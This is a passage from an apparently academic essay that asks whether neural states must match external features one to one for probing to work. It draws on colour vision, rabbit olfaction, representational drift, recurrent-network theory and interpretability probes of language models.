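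### Colour and the closed nervous system

A more radical argument came from research on colour vision in Chile. Humberto Maturana had earlier helped to record from the retinas of frogs and pigeons, looking for cells that respond to particular features of a scene. In 1968 he, Gabriela Uribe and Samy Frenk published *A Biological Theory of Relativistic Colour Coding in the Primate Retina*. By Maturana's later account, they first tried to match the activity of retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, with the wavelengths of the light. When this failed, they compared the activity with the colours that people report seeing.

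The mismatch between wavelength and colour can be seen without electrodes. When a white light and a red light shine on a white wall from different sides, a hand held in the red beam casts a shadow that receives only the white light, yet the shadow looks blue-green. A sheet of paper looks nearly the same white in daylight and under a yellowish lamp, although the light it reflects is quite different. The colour seen at a point therefore depends on the relation between that point and its surroundings, not just on the wavelengths there.

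Maturana generalised this into a claim about the whole nervous system, which he developed in *Biology of Cognition* (1970). The reasoning has three steps:

1. Colour experience does not correspond to the physical stimulus, but it does correspond to relations of activity among neurons.
2. More generally, the nervous system's own structure determines how its activity changes, and outside events only trigger those changes.
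3. The nervous system is therefore a closed network, in which activity leads only to further activity, and its states are not a map of an external world.

According to the first step, neural states relate to wavelength in both ways: *one value, several states* and *one state, several values*. But the external feature could be surface reflectance, the fraction of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength, rather than wavelength at a single point. The sheet of paper has the same reflectance in daylight and under the lamp, which fits its constant appearance well. Comparing a point with its surroundings is a sensible way to estimate reflectance when the lighting is unknown, although the estimate goes wrong in unusual arrangements such as the coloured shadow. Neural states can therefore match one external feature poorly and another well.

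Gallistel similarly claims, in his commentary on Brette, that the brain's encoding of colour captures much of the information in the reflectances of natural surfaces. Brette objects that species in the same surroundings can have colour vision with different numbers of dimensions, so the statistics of natural scenes cannot by themselves explain colour vision. That is a good objection to a theory in which the world alone determines the code, but it would not count against decoding, because a decoder could recover different distinctions from each species.

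The second step is true in a sense, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The effect of light on a retina depends on how the retina works, just as the effect of a sentence on a language model depends on the model's weights. A decoder only needs different feature values to trigger reliably different states. A transformer's own structure clearly determines its response, and the truth probe still works on it. If "closed" means that outside events make no systematic difference to neural activity, the claim is false, because animals can find food by sight. The claim is compatible with decoding if it means only that internal structure determines what difference those events make.

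### The same odour after new training

In colour vision the context is the rest of the scene, while in experiments on smell it also included the animal's history. *How Brains Make Chaos in Order to Make Sense of the World* (Skarda and Freeman, 1987) drew on recordings from rabbits, made with an array of 64 electrodes on the surface of the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose. Each inhalation produced a short burst of oscillation with much the same waveform at every electrode, but its amplitude varied from place to place. The 64 amplitudes could therefore summarise a burst as a kind of contour map.

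The researchers trained the rabbits to respond to particular odours and compared the maps of activity. As long as the training stayed the same, a rabbit had a stable, distinct map for each odour it had learned. When the rabbit learned a new odour, or when the consequences of a familiar one changed, the maps for the familiar odours changed even though the chemical stimuli stayed the same. Returning to an earlier odour did not restore its earlier map.

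Skarda and Freeman concluded that the olfactory bulb does not store a fixed representation of each odour. They proposed that its activity patterns arise from chaotic dynamics, which learning reshapes, and that the patterns reflect what an odour means to the animal. The argument requires both that a representation of an odour would have to stay the same as long as the odour does, and that the bulb's patterns change even when the odour does not.

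The experiments support the second premise, at least for the activity that surface electrodes can detect. These electrodes record the summed activity of many cells, which may hide stable responses in individual ones. The first premise is much more doubtful. The results are a case of *one value, several states*, with the rabbit's training as the context. They do not show two odours sharing a map at the same stage of training. An experimenter could tell the learned odours apart by their maps, and could fit another decoder to the new maps after the rabbit had learned something new. The experiments count against fitting a decoder once and continuing to use it as the animal learns.

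### Representational drift

The rabbits' maps changed when the rabbits learned something. Later studies found that neural activity can also change over days or weeks while the stimulus and the animal's behaviour apparently stay the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

Driscoll, Pettit, Minderer and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, studied mice that had already learned to navigate a virtual maze, where a visual cue indicated whether to turn left or right at the end. For about a month, the researchers tracked individual cells in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in navigation and decisions, using a fluorescent signal of calcium, which rises when a neuron fires. The relation between a cell's activity and the task was mostly stable within a day but changed substantially over weeks. Cells that had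 carried information about the turn or the mouse's position stopped doing so, and others took their place. The population nevertheless had similar statistical properties each day, and the information in it stayed stable for over a week.

In *Representational Drift in Primary Olfactory Cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi, Axel and colleagues (2021) recorded electrically from single neurons in the piriform cortex of mice, the next main stage after the olfactory bulb, over several weeks. On any given day, they could use the neurons' activity to distinguish the odours. But a linear classifier trained on the first day's recordings was close to chance after 32 days. Pairing an odour with a shock did not stabilise the responses. Smelling the same odour every day slowed the drift, which sped up again when the daily exposure stopped.

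The argument from drift assumes that a mapping between states and features must hold over time for the brain to rely on it. The recordings show that in some areas the mapping holds for no more than a few weeks, yet the animals go on behaving normally. So normal behaviour does not depend on a fixed mapping, at least in those areas. This is a case of *one value, several states*, with the date as the context. Drift affects a decoder trained on the first day as the third lamp affected a probe trained in context 0. The information is present, but the old weights no longer extract it.

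How serious this is depends on whether the changes are orderly. Many neurons in the hippocampus fire at particular places. Ziv, Burns, Cocker and colleagues (2013) tracked thousands of these cells for weeks while mice explored a familiar environment (*Long-Term Dynamics of CA1 Hippocampal Place Codes*). A different subset took part in the place code each day, with an overlap of only about 15 to 25% between any two days. But the cells in the overlap kept their preferred places, and there were enough of them to decode the mouse's position accurately. A fixed decoder can therefore keep working despite a great deal of turnover if the remaining cells continue to represent the same things.

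Rule, Loback, Raman and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Task Information from an Unstable Neural Population*, analysed long-term recordings from the parietal cortex. They found that the drift in neural activity was far more orderly than chance would predict, which helped a linear readout. But some of the drift was in directions that affected the readout, so a fixed readout kept getting less accurate. They calculated that the weight changes needed to keep up were small enough to be biologically plausible, and a simple learning rule could make them, keeping the readout accurate over many days.

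A third possibility is that activity changes neuron by neuron while a simpler pattern across the population persists. Gallego, Perich, Chowdhury and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term Stability of Cortical Population Dynamics Underlying Consistent Behavior*, recorded from monkeys that performed a reaching task for up to two years. Decoders that used the recorded neurons directly became much less accurate. When the researchers instead reduced each day's activity to a few patterns of covariation and aligned these between days, they could decode the movements throughout. The electrodes picked up different neurons over time, so the loss of accuracy was partly due to changes in the recording rather than drift in the brain. Whatever caused the loss, the successful alignment means that a set of relations within the population persisted and that a decoder could use them after a change of coordinates.

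### A network whose states wander while its function stays fixed

In an animal it is hard to be sure that nothing relevant has changed, because a mouse may hold its whiskers differently or pay less attention after a month in the same maze. In an artificial network one can prove that the function is constant. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not All Solutions Are Created Equal*, did this for linear networks with a single hidden layer, which compute

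h = W₁x and y = W₂h

where x is the input, h the hidden state and y the output. The output depends on the weights only through the product W₂W₁. Take any invertible matrix G, replace W₁ with GW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂G⁻¹. Then

(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁) = W₂W₁

so the network computes exactly the same function as before. But every hidden state has changed from h to Gh. There are infinitely many such matrices, so the same function is compatible with infinitely many assignments of hidden states to inputs.

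Suppose the hidden layer has two units and the experimenter's decoder reads a feature from the first, with weights w = (1, 0). If G rotates the hidden states by 90 degrees, the state (h₁, h₂) becomes (−h₂, h₁). The old decoder now returns −h₂, which may have nothing to do with the feature. The correct weights are now (0, 1). In general, the new decoder is

w′ = (G⁻¹)ᵀw

because w′·(Gh) = w·h. A change of this type never destroys linear decodability, and anyone who knows G can correct the decoder without retraining it. Someone who doesn't know G can estimate it from inputs recorded before and after the change, or simply fit a new probe.

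Braun, Grant and Saxe let a network's weights vary among solutions that compute the same function. The hidden states drifted, and a decoder fitted at the start became less accurate, while the network's output stayed the same. This reproduces the puzzling drift seen in brains, but in a system simple enough to understand completely. It shows that a constant function does not imply constant internal states, though it does not show that brains drift for the same reason.

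They also found that networks can have similar hidden states and compute different functions, so the converse inference fails as well. In their analysis, a network that must tolerate noise in its weights has to use hidden states with a structure specific to the task, but a network that must tolerate noise only in its inputs does not. If training tends to find solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights, the hidden states of real networks may be less arbitrary than the algebra alone permits.

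The choice of G also determines how much structure is preserved. A rotation keeps all distances and angles between states, so inputs with similar states before the change have similar states after it. Stretching one axis doesn't preserve all these distances and angles. In a nonlinear network, most choices of G would alter the function, because the nonlinearity comes between the two sets of weights. But swapping any two hidden units together with their connections leaves the function unchanged, and that is enough to make a decoder that reads a particular unit fail.

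### What carries over to a trained model

The internal state of a language model depends on the text x and the weights θ:

s = f(x; θ)

A trained model's θ is normally frozen during use, so the same text produces the same state a month later, apart from tiny rounding differences. Drift and the effect of new learning on the rabbits' maps would both correspond to changes in θ, so these findings pose no problem for a probe on a frozen model.

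They do matter once someone trains the model further and keeps the old probe. Further training starts from the existing weights and may leave the relevant direction almost where it was, but the model's unchanged answers would not be evidence of this, as the linear network shows. The remedy, which is cheap, is to run the labelled examples through the new model and measure the probe's accuracy again. A second training run from a different random start is a harder case, because nothing obliges the two networks to use the same coordinates, even if they give the same answers. (Sparse autoencoders can differ between training runs even when the model underneath is the same, but then it is the decoder that has changed.)

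Freezing the weights does not prevent context dependence, because context acts through x. The truth of a sentence about Paris is one property of the text that the model receives. The text's language and wording, the instructions and everything earlier in the conversation act as Rahnev's Θ, and they can alter the state every time someone uses the model. Some language models do show such effects within a single conversation.

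Two other difficulties that Rahnev raises for decoding in brains are much milder for interpretability probes. Neural activity never stops, so it is unclear which stretch of it counts as the response to a stimulus, but an experimenter can specify a transformer's state by its layer and token. A brain that used Bayes' theorem to infer the probable stimulus from a neural response would already have to know the set of possible stimuli. For a probe, the person who labels the data supplies the set of possible values.

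Brette illustrates the drawback of that convenience with a bureaucrat whose only form has a box for the orientation of a bar. The bureaucrat has to fill in the box even when there is no bar. Similarly, a truth probe returns a probability for every state, including the state at the end of a question or a line from a recipe, neither of which is true or false. The probe's accuracy on true and false sentences about cities doesn't show what that probability means for a question or a recipe line.

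## Recurrent networks, whose states depend on history

A recurrent network's state is its only record of past inputs, so context acts through the state. The state depends on the whole input history, and the same feature value can occur after many different histories. These facts rule out a stable mapping between states and feature values, and so count against decoding, only if "stable mapping" means one state for each value.

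### The same word in different sentences

One of Elman's larger experiments illustrates how much the hidden states at the same word can vary. He generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. He joined the sentences without breaks and trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word. He encoded each word as a 31-bit string with a single 1, so the inputs for "boy" and "girl" were no more alike than those for "boy" and "smash". After six passes through the text, Elman froze the weights and recorded the hidden state at each of the roughly 27,000 words.

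He then grouped the states by similarity, which produced a branching tree. Every occurrence of a word fell within that word's own branch, but no two had exactly the same state. Within the branch for "boy", the occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly sat together, as did those at the end. The branch for "girl" was arranged the same way.

This is a case of *one value, several states*, with the current word as the feature and the earlier words as the context. The variation is useful to the network because a verb normally follows "boy" at the start of a sentence, whereas a new sentence follows it at the end. An experimenter can still read the current word from the state, because states for different words stay in separate branches.

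The context can supply information that the word itself lacks. Elman invented a word, "zog", gave it an input pattern that the network had never received, and put it wherever "man" could occur in a new set of sentences. Without further training, the average state at "zog" had the same relation to the states of other words as the average state at "man" had before. The network had learned nothing about "zog", so this similarity must have come from the surrounding words. Elman concluded that these states are not representations of words in the usual sense, since they also reflect what came before.

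### What a correct network must keep apart

A network that performs its task correctly can't let its states vary in just any way. Call two input histories members of the same *predictive class* if they call for the same outputs on every possible continuation. The argument that some mapping must exist has four steps:

1. In a recurrent network without randomness, the present state and the later inputs together determine all later outputs.
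2. If two histories lead to the same state, the network therefore gives the same outputs after both, whatever comes next.
3. If the task calls for different outputs on some continuation, the network must then be wrong in at least one of the two cases.
4. A network that is always correct therefore puts histories from different predictive classes into different states.

Every state that such a network reaches belongs to exactly one predictive class. There is thus a function π from reached states onto classes. It also respects the order of events:

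π(F(s, x)) = δ(π(s), x)

F is the network's rule for updating its state s after input x, and δ gives the class that results when x extends a history. Updating the state and then looking up its class gives the same result as looking up the class first and then updating it with δ. The map π from states to classes is therefore a homomorphism. The argument doesn't require a function from each class back to a single state.

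Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks that imitate a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state and the output for each input. They assumed that the network imitates the machine perfectly and that the machine has no redundant states. Under these assumptions, a whole region of network states usually behaves like one machine state. Merging all the network states that behave alike, and ignoring those not needed for the imitation, gives a system isomorphic to the machine. The isomorphism therefore pairs each machine state with a group of network states, so a decoder only has to identify the group.

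The argument assumes perfect performance on every continuation, which no language model achieves. It does not limit how complicated π can be, so a linear probe may be unable to compute it. The argument also covers only features that the predictive class determines, so a network can discard any others.

### Parity and the forgotten last bit

Suppose a network reads a string of bits and must report, after each one, whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The strings fall into only two predictive classes. "11" and "0000" belong to the same class because both contain an even number of 1s, so the correct reports for any continuation are the same after either string.

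The smallest machine for this task has two states, "even" and "odd". It changes state when it reads a 1 and stays put when it reads a 0. Suppose an experimenter tries to decode the last bit of a random string from the machine's final state. If the string has at least two bits, the state "even" is equally likely to have come from "even" followed by 0 or from "odd" followed by 1. The same holds for "odd", so no decoder can do better than 50%, even though the machine used the last bit to update its state.

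A recurrent network can do the same task with two hidden units that are each either 0 or 1. Let p = h₁ − h₂ be computable from the previous state, and let the new state be

h₁ = 1 if x + p is at least 1, otherwise 0

h₂ = 1 if x + p is at least 2, otherwise 0

The network starts at (0, 0) and is still there after reading "0000". When it reads "11" instead, the first 1 moves it to (1, 0) and the second moves it to (1, 1). Both strings have even parity, but they end in different states. A linear decoder can still read parity perfectly, because h₁ − h₂ is 0 for strings with an even number of 1s and 1 for strings with an odd number.

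This network also retains some information about the last bit. The state (0, 0) occurs only after a 0, and (1, 1) only after a 1, while (1, 0) can follow either. For long random strings, the first two states each occur 25% of the time and (1, 0) occurs 50% of the time, so the best decoder identifies the last bit correctly 75% of the time. If a network also stored the last bit separately, a decoder could identify it correctly every time.

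| Network | States it reaches | Best decoder for parity | Best decoder for the last bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest machine | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Two hidden units | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| Parity and last bit stored separately | 4 | 100% | 100% |

All three give identical outputs on every string, so testing their behaviour can't predict how well a probe for the last bit will do. The failure of such a probe is not evidence that the network has misread its input.

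### Kolen's two demonstrations

By the early 1990s, several groups were trying to recover the function π. They trained recurrent networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey fixed rules. They then divided the space of internal states into a limited number of regions, treated each region as one state of a finite-state machine, and recorded how the network moved between regions. The method relies on a clustering hypothesis, that states with the same future behaviour lie close together and apart from other states. The argument from predictive classes doesn't imply this, since it requires only that different classes have different states, which may be close together.

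In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen (1993) showed how badly the hypothesis can fail. He built a network of three units that receives no input and repeatedly updates its own state. It outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step the ball had stretched in one direction. At the seventh step some points gave A and others B for the first time, and by the fiftieth the points had spread over the whole range of states that the network visits in the long run. If a method treats the original ball as one machine state, that "state" has several different futures, and using smaller regions only delays the problem.

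The effect can occur even when the state is a single number, x. Suppose each step doubles x and drops the whole-number part, a rule Kolen also used as an illustration, and the output is A if x is below one half and B otherwise. Starting points of 0.2 and 0.201 give the same outputs for eight steps. At the ninth step they reach 0.4 and 0.912, so the outputs differ.

This does not contradict the argument for π. The states 0.2 and 0.201 are different and belong to different predictive classes, because they eventually lead to different outputs. But a decoder that rounds cannot distinguish them, so they appear to be a case of *one state, several values*. A mapping from exact states to classes can therefore exist and still be useless to an experimenter with limited precision and limited examples.

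In Kolen's other demonstration, a point moves around a circle at a constant speed, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. Each turn adds a run of r's and then a run of l's to the record, and the two runs differ in length by at most one. The records for points of many speeds together form a context-free language that no finite-state machine can recognise, because the machine would have to count without limit. If the observer instead divides the circle into left, centre and right, the records of the same motion form a context-sensitive language, which requires a still more powerful machine. Kolen concluded that the researcher's bias determines whether a physical system counts as equivalent to a particular machine.

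That objection is strong against claims such as "this network *is* a finite-state machine with five states", but weaker against a probe, whose labels are fixed in advance. The choice of regions affects the grammar of the record, but not whether an observer can tell which region the state is in.

### How noise limits the number of classes

Kolen's three-unit network magnifies tiny differences, so it is poorly suited to any task that must tolerate small errors. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network that robustly performs a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the smallest machine that can perform it. In the version of robustness that Tiňo and colleagues describe, the network must still accept and reject the right strings when an error smaller than some fixed size ε displaces its state at every step, as rounding does in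 a computer. The regions of states that count as "accept" and "reject" must also be closed, meaning they include their own boundaries.

*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of an online textbook, summarises the conditions under which a recurrent network implements a state machine. The network's states must fall into separate closed regions, one for each state of the machine, and each region must have an interior, so it can't be just a point or a line. Starting the network anywhere in a region must give the same outputs as starting the machine in the corresponding state. If input x takes the machine from state q to state r, it must also take every point in q's region into r's region.

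Noise has this effect because the states a correct network reaches after histories of different classes must be at least ε apart. If two such states, s and s′, were closer, an error could displace s to exactly s′. The network would then treat the two histories alike and be wrong on some continuation. Since the units' activity is bounded, there is room for only a limited number of classes. With two units that range from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, for example, there can be at most 154 classes, because no more than that many discs of radius 0.05 could fit by area.

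Casey also concluded that a noisy network of fixed size can perform only finite-state computations. His proof contained an error, which he acknowledged in a later note, *Correction to Proof* (Casey, 1998). The note restates the underlying theorem more generally and gives a corrected proof.

Kolen's first demonstration doesn't apply to the robust networks covered by the theorem, since a network that sends neighbouring points to different outputs within seven steps is not robust to errors as large as the distance between those points. The theorem also means that a robust network can't have a one-to-one mapping, because every region with an interior contains infinitely many points, all of which must stand for the same machine state. But the theorem doesn't show that the regions are easy to separate with a flat boundary, which a linear probe would need, or that any particular trained network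 is robust.

Experiments with small networks suggest that training can produce such regions. When Tiňo and colleagues trained a network with two state units on a machine with three states, the network's state space divided into three connected regions of simple shape. Inputs that leave the machine's state unchanged drew the network towards a single point inside the matching region. In a network with three units, a cycle of five machine states became a repeating loop of five points. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added a little noise to the units during training. The units moved towards their extreme values and, as one would expect from Casey's result, the network's states formed clusters that resembled the states of a finite-state machine, with stable and predictable transitions.

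A network can have tidy regions and still be incorrect, however. Tiňo and colleagues also discuss networks that handle short strings correctly but fail on long ones. In these networks, a region at first behaves like the correct machine state, then gradually stops doing so as the same input repeats. Researchers can still extract the correct machine from such a network. A decoder that works on short inputs may therefore describe a computation that the network can't keep up on longer ones.

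### Clusters before any training

Clusters can also appear without any learning. Kolen and others had noticed this in the 1990s, and Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explained it. Researchers usually start training from small random weights. With small weights, each input symbol brings any two states closer together, by at least a constant factor C below 1. If two histories end in the same r symbols, the distance between their final states is at most

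Cʳ · √N

where N is the number of hidden units and each unit's activity lies between 0 and 1. With 16 units and C = 0.5, two histories that share their last ten symbols end up within 0.004 of each other, however different their beginnings were. An untrained network therefore groups histories by their most recent symbols.

In many sequences, the next symbol can be predicted mostly from the recent past. Tiňo and colleagues tested this with 10,000 measurements of a laser whose output fluctuated chaotically. They converted the changes between measurements into four symbols and used the last 2,000 for testing. They passed the sequence through an untrained network, sorted the network's states into clusters and counted which symbol tended to follow each cluster. Their measure of error is 0 for perfect prediction and 1 for guessing evenly among the four symbols. The untrained network scored 0.17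 on average and the fully trained one 0.14. A conventional statistical model that predicts from a variable number of past symbols scored 0.20.

They then used a language of nested strings such as 1243, in which every 1 needs a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, in reverse order. The recent past is not enough here, because the first symbol determines the last one however long the string is. Clusters from the untrained network scored 0.68, while trained networks reached about 0.52, closing nearly four fifths of the gap to the best possible score of 0.477.

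Parity is a more extreme case. Changing the first bit of a 20-bit string always reverses its parity, but in the untrained network described above it would move the final state by less than 0.00001. The network's states would still form clusters, but the clusters would be almost unrelated to parity.

A probe for the current word, or for anything that depends on the last few words, might therefore succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Elman reports a related warning from Tony Plate that the average states for "boy" and "girl" would resemble each other even before training, because the two follow the same kinds of words. Elman checked the individual states to guard against this, but an untrained network's states might also cluster by word, because occurrences of the same word share their latest input. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network is an easy way to find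 out how much of the probe's accuracy is due to training. Tiňo and colleagues recommend a comparison of this kind for claims about what a recurrent network has learned.

### Position stored as magnitude

A trained network may also hold exactly the information an experimenter wants in a form that the usual tools can't read. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained networks to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them in order. Their networks used gated recurrent units, which update the state as

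hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

where uₜ is new content, zₜ is a list of gates between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. An open gate lets in new content, and a closed one keeps the old. Networks with 48 to 1,024 units all learned the task, with between 95% and 100% of sequences repeated exactly.

At the end of the input, a single state has to contain the entire sequence. The linear representation hypothesis suggests that each position has its own set of directions in that state. To test this, Csordás and colleagues searched for such directions, replaced the part of the state for one position with the corresponding part from another sequence, and checked whether the network produced the expected mixture of the two sequences. They also tried directions for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Both attempts failed completely in the smallest networks.

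The gates of those networks closed gradually and all together as the sequence went on, so each token entered the state at a different scale. The researchers hypothesized that a token might have the same direction in every position, with its magnitude indicating the position. They called these "onion representations" because you have to remove the outer layer to reach the next. They tested the idea by subtracting the old token's vector from the state and adding the new one's, both scaled for the position.

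| Share of successful edits, by number of units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for each neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A separate magnitude for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

A simplified version of the code shows why a linear probe has trouble with it. Let a and b each be +1 or −1, and let the state be the single number

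h = a + 0.1·b

The four possible states are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. The sign of h gives a. But b alternates between −1 and +1 along this list, so a linear decoder, which has only one threshold, gets b right for at most three of the four states. A fixed decoder can get b right for all four by first reading a from the sign of h, then subtracting a from h and taking the sign of the remainder, 0.1·b. This is possible because each state has only one value of b, even though two states share each value.

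Csordás and colleagues found the same pattern in the networks with 64 units. Neither linear probes nor a standard nonlinear probe that predicted all positions at once could recover the sequence from the final state. A decoder that received each decoded token as input, and so could remove it before reading the next, did recover the sequence. A probe designed for the layered code did too. Csordás and colleagues write that a decoder without this feedback can't read such a code. Their results support this well for the probes they trained, but in principle the whole procedure of decoding and removing tokens one by one is a single fixed function from the state to the sequence.

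The experiment is a clear counterexample to the strong claim that networks encode *all* concepts as directions, but it is less clear how often the exception matters. The larger networks did have separate directions for each position, and the small networks also used a linear code when they didn't receive their own output as input. A compact code is useful in small networks because 30 tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, and 64 dimensions can't hold that many directions at right angles to one another. Csordás and colleagues point out that large language models may face a similar constraint, because they have to fit an enormous number of features into each state. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that a layered code suits reading items in order much better than looking them up at random.

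The table also shows that, at 1,024 units, edits based on directions succeeded every time and those based on magnitudes succeeded 94% of the time. Both descriptions of the code predict the network's behaviour well, so a successful edit does not show that the description behind it is the only correct one.

### Beliefs instead of clusters

The machines so far had a small number of classes with sharp boundaries. Predicting text is usually a matter of probabilities, and then the classes can form a continuum. Suppose someone draws one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 75% of the time and the other 25%. By Bayes' theorem, after h heads and t tails the probability that it is the first coin is

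p = 3ʰ⁻ᵗ / (3ʰ⁻ᵗ + 1)

and the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.25 + 0.5p. Only the difference between heads and tails matters. "Heads, tails" and "tails, heads" both give p = 0.5, and "heads, heads, tails" gives the same 0.75 as a single head. Each value of the difference is one predictive class, and the number p, an ideal observer's belief about the coin, identifies it.

There are infinitely many classes here, and their values of p get closer together near 0 and 1. After ten more heads than tails p is 0.99998, and after eleven it is 0.999994, a difference that barely affects the prediction for the next toss. But if ten tails follow, p becomes 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. A network trained only to predict the next toss will therefore predict later tosses better if it preserves distinctions that hardly affect its present output. By the earlier argument about spacing,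 a noisy network of fixed size can't preserve all of them, so its predictions can only be approximately right.

Beliefs of this kind are a natural target for a probe, since they vary smoothly and the experimenter can calculate them exactly when the source of the data is known. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai et al., 2024) trained transformers on sequences from simple hidden processes and used linear regression to recover the ideal beliefs from the internal states. The regression worked even where the possible beliefs formed an intricate fractal. The recovered beliefs also contained information about the future beyond the next token. This is good evidence that next-token training can produce a linear code for the predictive class, though the models were small and the data artificial.

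### Transformers and newer recurrent models

Recurrent networks have returned to language modelling with designs such as Mamba and RWKV, which avoid the growing amount of computation that attention needs over long texts. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) tested several transformer interpretability tools on these models. These included steering a model by adding a vector to its states, reading its likely prediction from intermediate layers, and probing for correct answers in models trained to give wrong ones under certain conditions. Most of the tools still worked. Linear methods can evidently work in larger recurrent models even though the states depend on history. Similarly, Csordás and colleagues found linear codes in their larger networks but not in the smallest.

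The argument from predictive classes must be modified for transformers. In Elman's network, the present hidden state has to contain everything about the past that will matter later. In a transformer, the computation at later tokens can also use the stored states of earlier ones. Two histories from different predictive classes must therefore differ somewhere in their stored states, but the state at the latest token may be the same for both.

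A model that reads "Anna unwrapped a violin. She put it on the table." may need information about the violin later, perhaps to predict that Anna will play it. A recurrent network must then still have some trace of the violin in its state at the final full stop. A transformer doesn't need to keep that trace there, because it can attend to the word "violin" later. Its last-layer state at the full stop has to contain only enough to predict the next token. If a probe at the full stop fails to find the violin, the information may still be available at an earlier token.

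Mamba and RWKV fall between these cases. They carry a fixed-size memory from token to token, but it is spread over many layers. A probe normally reads one vector, at one layer and one token, which is only part of that memory. The guarantee again applies to the whole memory.

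## What a supervised probe has to assume

Neural states often fail to match external features one to one, in rabbits' olfactory bulbs as well as in small recurrent networks. Someone could turn this into a general argument against probing:

1. A probe reads a feature from internal states with one fixed rule.
2. Such a rule works only if states and feature values match one to one.
3. Neural states do not match feature values in this way.
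4. Probing therefore rests on a false assumption.

The first premise is true of any fixed decoder by definition, and the third holds for almost any network that registers context, but the second is false. As the truth probe and the lamp example showed, an error-free decoder needs only that each state correspond to a single value, and any number of states can share the same value. A linear probe also needs a flat boundary between states with different values, but the groups on either side can have any size and shape.

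A critic could replace the second premise with a true one, that an error-free rule requires each state to correspond to only one value. The third premise would then have to be that some states correspond to several values, and much of the evidence for the original premise doesn't support this. The rabbits had several maps for one odour, and Elman's network had hundreds of states for one word, but neither finding involves one state corresponding to several values.

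### Four requirements and the claims that need them

A probe still needs something from the states. There are four possible requirements, starting with the weakest:

1. In the tested data, no state occurs with two values of the feature.
2. A decoder from a chosen class, such as the linear ones, separates the states of different values, including states it was not trained on.
3. The same decoder keeps working, with the same weights, wherever anyone later uses it.
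4. The network itself relies on what the decoder reads.

If errors are negligible, a decoder that works everywhere also works on the tested data, and success on that data proves that the states are separate. But a probe may read a direction perfectly in every context even if the network relies on that direction in only a few contexts or none. Claims about reliance therefore need causal evidence from interventions.

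How much a researcher has to establish depends on the claim. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that decoding is indispensable for finding out whether a speech model stores the speaker's identity, which matters for privacy. Any decoder that an attacker could build is enough for that purpose, however complicated. Gurnee and Tegmark's claim that linear probes can read places and dates from language models requires a linear decoder. Calling a direction a "truth direction" requires more, because the name is hardly justified if the direction separates true from false only in sentences about cities. Monitoring a model with a probe also requires the probe to keep working as a conversation goes on. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Emergent World Representations* that their Othello network uses an internal board to predict moves, which requires showing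 that the network's predictions depend on that board.

### Why some decoder almost always exists

Keeping the states of different values separate turns out to be very easy. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, measured how much a state R reveals about a property T, such as a word's part of speech, by the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

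where H(T) is the uncertainty about T beforehand and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once R is known. Processing a sentence S can't add information about its grammar, so the states of BERT, a widely studied language model, contain at most as much as the sentence. If every sentence also produces its own unique states, an ideal observer could work back from the states to the sentence, so they contain at least as much too:

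I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S))

By the same reasoning, the state at a single token would be enough to identify the whole sentence. The proof assumes that no two tokens, in any sentences, have exactly the same state. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, although they set aside the rounding that real computers do. They conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

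Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this assumption for transformers that generate text. ("Injective" means one-to-one.) For two different prompts, let D(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token states, as a function of the model's weights θ. The proof has three steps:

1. The components of the transformer are smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), and so is D. A function of this type is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it.
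2. For any two prompts, one can construct weights that give them different states, so D is not zero everywhere.
3. Finitely many steps of gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot squeeze a spread-out distribution of starting weights into such a thin set.

Different prompts therefore have different last-token states with probability one, both before and after training. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no two the same. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the exact prompt from the states at every position. It works from left to right, trying tokens until the network produces the observed state, and it made no errors on 100 prompts of 20 tokens with GPT-2 Small. Recovering a prompt from the last state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave designing an efficient method to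 future work.

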